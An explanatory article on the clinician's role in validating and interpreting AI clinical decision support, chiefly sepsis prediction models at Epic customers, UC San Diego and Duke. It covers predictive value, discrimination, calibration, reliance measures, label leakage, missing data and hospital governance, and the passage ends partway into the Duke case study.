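# The clinician's role in validating and interpreting AI clinical decision support

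## What a clinical prediction model does and what the clinician adds

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. It may warn that two drugs interact, estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight, or list possible diagnoses in prose. Every such tool makes errors. Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a nurse or physician, and they count on that person to notice when the advice is wrong for the patient being treated. AI specialists (the data scientists, machine-learning engineers and clinical informaticians who build, test and maintain the models) can measure how often a model errs across thousands of patients.

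Many of the best-documented examples involve sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of other illnesses, so many hospitals run prediction models that turn each patient's data into a risk score and update it throughout the day. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, is probably the largest US supplier of these scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025.

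### One score, from the record to the bedside

The University of California San Diego built its own model, COMPOSER, and switched it on in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the route a score takes.

Nurses and physicians record vital signs, order laboratory tests, give drugs and note existing diseases. These entries, along with the patient's age and sex, are the only information the COMPOSER model uses. Once an hour, software pulls them for every patient in the department and passes them to the model, a neural network that outputs the risk of sepsis beginning within the next four hours. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) explains how the AI specialists also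 enabled the model to abstain. COMPOSER compares each case with its training data and labels it "indeterminate" if the two are too different, whether because of a typing error, missing values or an unusual patient.

The software then writes the score into the patient's record, together with the variables that contributed most to it. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, an alert appears when the nurse opens the chart. The nurse can answer that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or a workup is already under way, or that they will notify the physician immediately, which they can do from a message window in the alert. The physician decides about antibiotics and fluids. Answering "no infection suspected" silences the alert for 8 hours, and either of the other answers silences it for 12. Over the first five months, the system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse.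 Nurses chose to notify the physician in more than half of cases and closed about 5.9% of alerts without answering.

Before any nurse saw an alert, the model went through a silent trial, in which it ran on live data without showing its output to the treating clinicians. A team of physicians reviewed the scores, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. The AI specialists still track the inputs on a dashboard and recalculate performance every two weeks to check for drift, a change in patients, practice or records that alters how well the model works.

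At Duke University Hospital, a committee of nursing, physician and administrative leaders had authority over a similar tool called Sepsis Watch. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that the committee received weekly figures and approved every change to the tool. Duke also divided the bedside work differently. One rapid-response nurse screened the scores on a tablet and called the emergency physician, and patients went onto the treatment list only after the attending physician confirmed that they needed treatment.

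When a hospital buys a model, the vendor chooses the inputs and the algorithm, and sets conditions for using it that someone at the hospital must know. Epic, for example, advises customers to disregard sepsis scores from the first hour of a visit if no complete blood count is available yet.

The clinician mostly adds information that never reached the record, such as how the patient looks, what a relative has just said, or an obvious cause other than sepsis for a fast heartbeat. Duke instructed clinicians to weigh the score against everything else known about the patient before confirming or dismissing sepsis.

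Duke's model, however, used clinicians' actions as inputs, such as whether anyone had measured lactate (a blood test often ordered when sepsis is suspected) or given antibiotics, because these improved its predictions. A high score may therefore partly reflect a colleague's suspicion, and a physician who treats it as an independent second opinion would count that suspicion twice.

### What a clinician can check in each kind of tool

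A rule-based tool applies conditions that people wrote down. For instance, one common definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. A clinician who doubts an alert can look up each condition in the chart and find the value that triggered it. Sepsis Watch used both kinds of logic, with scripts that checked fixed criteria every five minutes and a neural network that updated its risk estimate every hour.

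A clinician can check whether a prediction model's inputs are right and whether the variables listed as most influential make sense for this patient. The calculation between them is harder to inspect. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression with fixed coefficients, and the second is a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Anyone who has the coefficients can recompute a regression score by hand, but nobody will do that for an ensemble of trees or a neural network during a shift. Duke's clinical leaders chose more accurate alerts over interpretability, reasoning that sepsis has many causes and that its treatment is largely the same for all of them.

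That trade-off makes the clinician depend on evidence about the model's past performance, which only the AI specialists can produce. It also reduces acceptance. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a study in which Joshi and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 21 hospital leaders at 15 US medical centres, who reported more distrust and confusion about machine-learning sepsis tools than about rule-based ones.

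A large language model (LLM), which learns from text and answers in prose, gives the clinician more to check. The clinician can compare each statement about the patient with the chart and each medical claim with a guideline, and can check whether the conclusion follows. This takes time and is easy to skip when the text is fluent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. The stated reasoning also may not reflect how the software reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. By that standard, "the overall picture is concerning" is not a useful reason, but "the potassium was 6.1 at 14:00" is, because the clinician can look up the value.

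### The basic measures

The performance of a tool that issues alerts is measured by counting true alerts, false alerts, missed patients, and patients who correctly triggered no alert. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it who don't. Calculating either requires knowing who has the condition, which nobody at the bedside knows yet. A nurse looking at an alert needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how common the condition is.

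If 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces 40 true alerts, and 95 false ones among the other 950 patients. If only 10 have it, the same model produces 8 true alerts and 99 false ones.

| Among 1,000 patients | 50 have the condition | 10 have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 8 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| False alerts | 95 | 99 |
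| Correctly no alert | 855 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135, about 30% | 8 of 107, about 7% |

In general form, with prevalence as the share of patients who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

People, including doctors, find this counterintuitive. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) works through the same figures for breast cancer screening and cites research in which physicians gave the sensitivity when asked for the positive predictive value. A clinician who made that mistake with the figures in the second column would believe an alert is 80% likely to be right, when the true figure is 7%. The absence of an alert is more dependable. About 1.2% of patients without an alert have the condition in the first column, and about 0.2% in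 the second.

*Discrimination* describes how well the model ranks patients, before anyone chooses a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC does not measure how often alerts are right. COMPOSER reached an AUROC of about 0.94 in emergency departments, but at the threshold chosen in San Diego, which catches 80% of cases, earlier testing had put its positive predictive value at 20.1%, meaning that about four in five alerts were false. Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, so a model can have a higher AUROC at one hospital than at another and still give a smaller share of correct alerts there. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model, the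 AUROC was higher at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.92 against 0.85), but alerts were right less often at MetroHealth (20% against 26%) because sepsis was about a third as common there.

Setting the alert threshold is partly a clinical decision, because lowering it catches more patients but adds false alarms, and someone has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. The San Diego team fixed the sensitivity and accepted the resulting number of alerts. The Duke team considered workload and agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour.

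*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should develop the condition. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but understates each patient's risk by half. Calibration matters most when a clinician acts on the probability itself, for example when deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify a drug with serious side effects.

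Such figures also depend on what the researchers counted. A sepsis model may score one patient hundreds of times during a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* distinguishes evaluations that count each patient once, often by the highest score, from those that count every score. Counting every score usually makes a model look much worse, because each alert must be right about the next few hours and not just about the whole admission.

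### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Even when a model's error rates are known, it can do good or harm depending on how people respond to it. Researchers distinguish *trust*, the belief that a system's output can be depended on, from *reliance*, which is acting on that output. They measure trust by questionnaire or interview. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that either can occur without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, and a physician may trust a model in general but reject its output in a particular case.

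*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), leaving about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust therefore learns something about their attitudes, but rather little about how they respond to alerts.

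Some of the advice is wrong, so the aim is *appropriate reliance* rather than more reliance. This means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and ask for a final decision. They exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the agreement was reliance or coincidence. When the two initially disagree and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible.

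| Clinician's first decision | Model's advice | Clinician then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | switches | Correct reliance on the model |
| Wrong | Right | stays | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | switches | Over-reliance |

One route to over-reliance is automation bias, the acceptance of automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The four outcomes yield two ratios:

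Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong and the model right

Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ all cases where the clinician was right and the model wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. Suppose a physician is at first wrong in 20 cases where the model is right, and switches to the model's answer in 12 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 12/20 = 0.6. In another 10 cases, the physician is at first right and the model is wrong, and the physician keeps the original answer in 7. Relative self-reliance is then 7/10 = 0.7. The advice corrected 12 decisions and made 3 wrong, a net gain of 9 correct decisions.

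A physician who always switched to the model's answer would correct 20 decisions and spoil 10, for a net gain of 10. The physician who judged case by case had a net gain of 9, but made only 3 new errors. Which approach is better depends on how harmful the errors are and on the mix of cases. If the model had been wrong in 20 of the cases that the physician had right, a physician who switched at the same rates would have corrected 12 decisions and spoiled 6, for a net gain of 6, while always switching would have gained nothing.

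Cruder measures do not separate correct switches from harmful ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines several, including *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. In the example, it is 15 out of 30, or 0.5. A physician who made 5 correct switches and 10 harmful ones would also score 0.5, despite a net loss of 5 correct decisions. The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, which is the reason for reporting both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

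Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person and model together outperform either one alone, which is a much harder test than scoring reasonably well on both ratios. Most of this research also does not study clinicians. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay participants or crowd workers. The definitions of the ratios apply to medicine, but whether the measured values also apply has to be tested.

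### What each kind of study can measure

Calculating the ratios requires the right answer and a record of what the clinician decided before seeing the advice. Few hospitals record that first decision, and the right answer may take days to emerge or never become certain. Studies of clinicians and AI therefore fall into several types, each of which provides only part of the evidence.

| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
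|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on past records | Discrimination, calibration, sensitivity, positive predictive value | What clinicians would do with the output |
| Organisational case study | Who did which task, in what order, at what cost | Whether another hospital would fare the same; whether patients benefited |
| Interview | Trust, reasons, complaints, workarounds | Actual reliance |
| Vignette experiment (written or recorded cases) | Both reliance ratios, and the effect of changing one feature of the advice | Behaviour under real workload, with real patients |
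| Usage log | Which alerts clinicians answered, ignored or overrode, and how fast | What they would have done without the alert |
| Randomised trial | The effect of the tool on decisions and outcomes | Often, which part of the tool or workflow caused it |

Even a retrospective test relies on clinicians' decisions to determine which patients had the condition. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient would therefore be counted as not having it, and an alert for that patient would be counted as a false alarm.

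Usage logs can also be misleading about an alert's effect on treatment. In the San Diego data, the expected time to antibiotics for an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify the physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. This difference isn't good evidence that the alert sped up treatment, because nurses presumably chose "notify" for the patients who looked sicker, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway. The analysis adjusted for age, other diseases and an organ-dysfunction score, but could not adjust for what the nurse saw.

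The same paper's main result comes from a before-and-after comparison, a common substitute for a randomised trial. Hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5% after launch, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected from earlier trends. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison department without the tool over the same months, and the difference was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

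Randomisation would provide stronger evidence, but it is difficult in practice. At Duke, a small group of trained nurses operated Sepsis Watch. If the hospital had randomised individual patients, the same nurses would have cared for both groups and applied what they learned from one group to the other. Sendak and colleagues therefore chose a before-and-after design for the pilot and proposed a later trial that would randomise whole sites.

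## Retrospective tests and case studies: checking the data and the model

Most checking of a prediction model happens before any clinician sees a score, using records of patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. AI specialists train the model on some of these records and measure its accuracy on the rest, called held-out data. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases, but not errors that run through all the records. Finding these often takes someone who knows how the hospital treats its patients.

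### Why a good test result missed the asthma problem

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a fixed weight. The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

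Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. But the model was meant to advise on admission, before anyone had treated the patient. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent people with asthma home because earlier patients with asthma had survived in intensive care.

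Testing on held-out data could not reveal this, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Asthma was associated with survival among them too, so using the pattern made the predictions more accurate. The test measured how well a model predicted deaths under existing care, but the admission decision depended on a patient's risk without that care. More records from the same hospitals would have had the same flaw.

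Finding and explaining the rule required both modellers and doctors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the modellers noticed the rule, which looks odd even to people without medical training, and raised it at the next project meeting. The doctors then worked out why it was probably true in the data. A modeller working alone might have deleted the rule as noise, or kept it because it improved accuracy.

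The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but set the network aside because nobody could tell what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

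Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable and from a few pairs of variables:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of death. For a patient with a 10% risk they are about −2.2, and a contribution of +1 raises that risk to about 23%. Because the contributions add up, the modellers can draw each one as a graph. A clinician can see that the asthma graph wrongly shows a lower risk, and the AI specialist can set it to zero or redraw it. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees, so the readable model was no less accurate in that comparison.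 Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had missed both patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

One weakness of editing a graph is that the redrawn value comes from human judgement. The records contain too few untreated patients with asthma to estimate their risk, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Retraining without the asthma variable could also shift part of its effect onto related variables, such as wheezing. Someone also has to read the graphs, which is harder when a model has many terms. The pneumonia model had 56, but a hospital readmission model in the same paper had more than 4,000, and for that model the researchers looked only at the most influential terms for a few patients. The case shows that a serious error can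 survive a standard accuracy test, but not how often this happens.

### Defining the outcome

Before a model is trained, someone must decide which past patients count as having had the condition, and from what time. No single test settles this for sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* used the second version of Epic's sepsis model to score 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

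| Definition | Main purpose | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

*At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

The model and the patients were the same in every row. A hospital that wanted the highest AUROC would choose SEP-1, and one that wanted the most correct alerts would choose Sepsis-3, the definition used in training. Clinicians are best placed to judge which definition matches the decision the alert should prompt, and AI specialists then write the database query that applies it. The two groups need to check the result together, as the Mass General Brigham team did by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. That sample was large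 enough to catch a gross coding mistake but not a rare one.

A definition of sepsis can also set the onset too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases is a small sample, and sepsis is easier to recognise in a vignette than on a busy ward. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, a warning three hours before the official onset would come after many clinicians would have wanted to act.

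The dispute over Epic's original model centred on the outcome definition. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, about 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. The positive predictive value was 12%, compared with 7% for picking patients at random, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

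Even fewer patients could have benefited from the alerts, because clinicians had already given many of the flagged patients timely antibiotics. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set its onset at the moment when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and discarded scores that came after an intervention. Although Singh did not call Epic's calculation wrong, he objected that it was of little use to a hospital because it gave the model credit for finding sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

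### Choosing the variables and the moment of prediction

Suppose a physician suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses these orders as inputs, so the patient's score rises at 14:15. The patient meets the formal criteria at 17:00. In a retrospective test, the higher score counts as a warning nearly three hours ahead, although it rose only because the physician had already suspected sepsis and acted. AI specialists call this *leakage*, meaning that information from the answer has got into the inputs.

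Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked the original Epic model for leakage by keeping only the scores from before a given event. The AUROC was 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, 0.53 for scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*), and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for scores from before the first sign of treatment. The scores from before treatment matter most because signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases (2 Minute Medicine, *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*).

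Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the inputs reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The result is consistent with her explanation but doesn't prove it, because the record also holds fewer measurements early in a stay, and any model would do worse with less information. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and published benefits for patients.

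Later tests suggest that the revised model has much less of this problem. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off from the formal onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores generated after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those generated after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision across thresholds also rose, so the restriction probably changed which patients remained in the comparison. Still, the paper's conclusion of "no significant degradation" seems too generous for a drop of this size. The revised model also still uses medication and procedure records as inputs.

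An AI specialist can delete every score after a chosen time with a few lines of code. Choosing the time is harder because a database doesn't mark which entries reflect a clinician's suspicion. A nurse or physician knows that a lactate order usually reflects suspicion, while a routine potassium test usually doesn't, and that local habits may differ between an emergency department and a surgical ward.

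### Missing data

Another problem with the pneumonia records was that they listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients. Caruana and colleagues investigated because the graph for heart rate looked strange, and they found no recorded values between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered zero for every rate considered normal, as well as for rates that nobody had measured. If a hospital had later entered an ordinary heart rate of 80, the model would have made a prediction in a range where it had no data.

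Whether a patient had a test can also help predict risk. The same model gave a lower risk to patients without a value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, presumably because doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked well. This works only while ordering habits stay the same. If a hospital starts testing everyone who arrives, healthy-looking patients will have values too, and a model that relied on missing values will lose some of the information it used.

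A statistician can count blanks and strange values, but explaining them takes someone who knows how staff fill in the record. At Mass General Brigham, the AI team replaced missing entries for oxygen delivery with "room air" and left all other blanks as they were. This makes sense if nurses record oxygen only when a patient receives it, but it would make a sick patient look healthier if a busy nurse had not yet entered the oxygen. Nurses can tell the team which is more common.

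Missing data sometimes leaves patients without a usable prediction. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria within the first hour of the visit and without a blood count. Epic advises disregarding such early scores, so the model gave no usable warning for these patients. The accuracy figures exclude them. A hospital that reads only the AUROC would not learn that the tool could not help almost a third of patients with sepsis at one site, and it might benefit more from faster blood tests than from a better algorithm.

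### Whether clinicians agree on the labels

Clinicians supply the "ground truth" for many medical AI models, which learn from labels that are clinical judgements, such as how ill someone is or whether a scan shows cancer. Some outcomes need no clinical opinion because hospitals record them directly, such as whether a patient died.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested what happens when those judgements differ. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each case showed six values: the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and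 ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. Half of these records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died.

They measured agreement with *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two raters agree on 52% of cases and chance alone would give 36%, kappa is 0.16 ÷ 0.64 = 0.25. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave (0.174 across all 11 models) than about patients who were about to die (0.267).

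Some of this may be noise from training on only 60 cases. But the consultants had disagreed to a similar degree about the original cases, and the differences were not all random. One consultant gave the middle rating, C, to 3.3% of cases and another to 36.7%. Models reproduced both consultants' ratings comparatively well, which suggests that each consultant followed a fairly consistent rule of their own. If a hospital trained a discharge model on one consultant's ratings, the model's advice to everyone would reflect that consultant's caution or boldness.

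The usual remedy is a majority vote. Here the model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of only 0.254. When the researchers took the vote only among consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. Selecting consultants this way is useful, but consistent ratings can still be wrong, and even 0.438 is too low for clinical use. The test was also harsh, because it counted a prediction as correct only if a patient who survived got an A and a patient who died got an E, and the consultants had given few cases an E.

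Disagreement of this size is common. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which kappa was 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions, 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 among clinicians looking for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports.

The claim about ground truth holds for only some labels. Clinicians supply expert opinion, and AI specialists can measure its reliability by having several people label the same cases and repeating some cases to check each person's consistency. These measurements don't show why two consultants disagree. They may have interpreted unclear instructions differently, one may have made a mistake, or they may treat such patients differently. Only the consultants can establish the reason, preferably before anyone trains a model.

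Definitions built from the record, such as Sepsis-3, do not avoid the problem either, because they too leave out any sepsis that nobody treated.

### Performance in different groups of patients

An overall AUROC can look good because most of the patients are easy to classify, so it can overstate how well a model performs on a ward physician's patients. At Mass General Brigham, about two-thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis. For predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal measurements.

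Clinicians can name the groups that matter, including those that demographic fields don't capture, such as people who have just had surgery. In an earlier study of the original model, the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several diseases. The AI specialist's task is to say when a group is too small to judge. The Mass General Brigham study had only one sepsis case among obstetric admissions, too few to judge how the model works for these patients.

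Wong and colleagues also audited the revised model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no sign that it did worse for any group for other reasons. But if clinicians at a hospital tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the overlooked patients are labeled as not having it, and an audit based on those labels will not find the problem.

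### Local validation and silent trials

A model that passes all these checks in one hospital can still fail in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of Epic's original model with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the performance of Epic's other tools also varied widely in independent tests and was lower than Epic's own figures. The obvious response is local validation, or testing a model on the data of the hospital that will use it, but many hospitals skip it.

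The revised sepsis model, released in 2022, has done better.

| Test | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021), Michigan | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026), four health systems | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026), four health systems | Revised | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
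| *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Mass General Brigham | Revised | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |

In a smaller 2025 test in one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUROC of 0.90 for the revised model and 0.77 for the original. This time the independent results are close to Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. One likely reason is that each hospital trains or adjusts the revised model on its own records. The 2026 tests all used models adapted this way, so they don't show how the model performs without local training.

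Most alerts are still false. The four health systems would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals also cannot copy each other's settings. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more patients with Emory's threshold. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using the revised model and more than 100 still using the original.

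The Mass General Brigham study was a silent trial. The AI team matched each of the model's inputs to the corresponding field in the local record and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. From mid-March to the end of August 2024, the software scored every adult patient in nine hospitals every 15 minutes and stored the scores where clinicians could not see them. The team did not change the model during that time. It then compared the scores with what had happened to the patients, checked week by week for drift, and found none.

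This has two advantages over a test on old records. The model has to work with data as they arrive, whereas an archive may include results and corrections that came in hours later. The scores also cannot influence the outcomes used to judge them. In the study by Wong and colleagues they could, because the four health systems were already using the alerts. An alert may prompt a physician to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help to qualify the patient as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers considered comparing both versions silently but could not, since the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to the revised model.

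A silent trial needs AI specialists to run the software and calculate the results, and clinicians to review individual cases, especially false alarms and missed patients. The results also let clinicians judge whether the workload is acceptable. At the best-balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the Mass General Brigham model would have flagged 21% of all visits, and about one in nine of those flags would have been correct. Neither old records nor a silent trial can show what physicians would have done with those flags.

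## Hospital case studies and surveys: who does what from selection to monitoring

After a silent trial, a hospital still has to decide who will receive the alerts, what that person should do with them, and who will notice if the model gets worse a year later. Evidence on these decisions comes mainly from detailed case studies of single hospitals and brief national surveys of many hospitals.

### How hospitals divide the work

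The table combines the arrangements at Duke University Hospital, which built its own sepsis tool, with a vendor's role when a hospital buys one.

| Task | Treating clinician | Clinical lead | AI specialist | Vendor | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Reports the problem | Defines the condition and the decision to support | Looks for existing tools and checks the data | Supplies accuracy figures and conditions of use | Approves the project and its budget |
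| Local testing | Reviews flagged charts | Agrees the alert threshold | Runs the silent trial and calculates accuracy | Adapts the model to local records | Decides whether to launch |
| Workflow design | Tries out the display | Decides who gets the alert and who acts on it | Builds the display and data feeds | Gives access to the record system | Approves new duties and staffing |
| Launch | Uses the tool and comments on it | Trains and persuades colleagues | Fixes faults | Supports the connection | Sets goals and reviews early results |
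| Monitoring | Reports false alarms and missed patients | Reviews individual cases | Tracks inputs, outputs and accuracy | Announces changes to the model | Approves every change |
| Withdrawal | Raises concerns | Recommends stopping and plans what replaces the tool | Measures any decline and switches the model off | Retires old versions | Makes the decision |

The roles depend on each other. An AI specialist can calculate how many alerts a threshold would produce, but a clinical lead has to judge whether the staff can respond to them, and a committee has to give the staff time to do so.

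### How Duke's clinicians shaped Sepsis Watch

Front-line clinicians at Duke proposed the project in October 2015, after a bad experience with an older warning system. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the older system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications.

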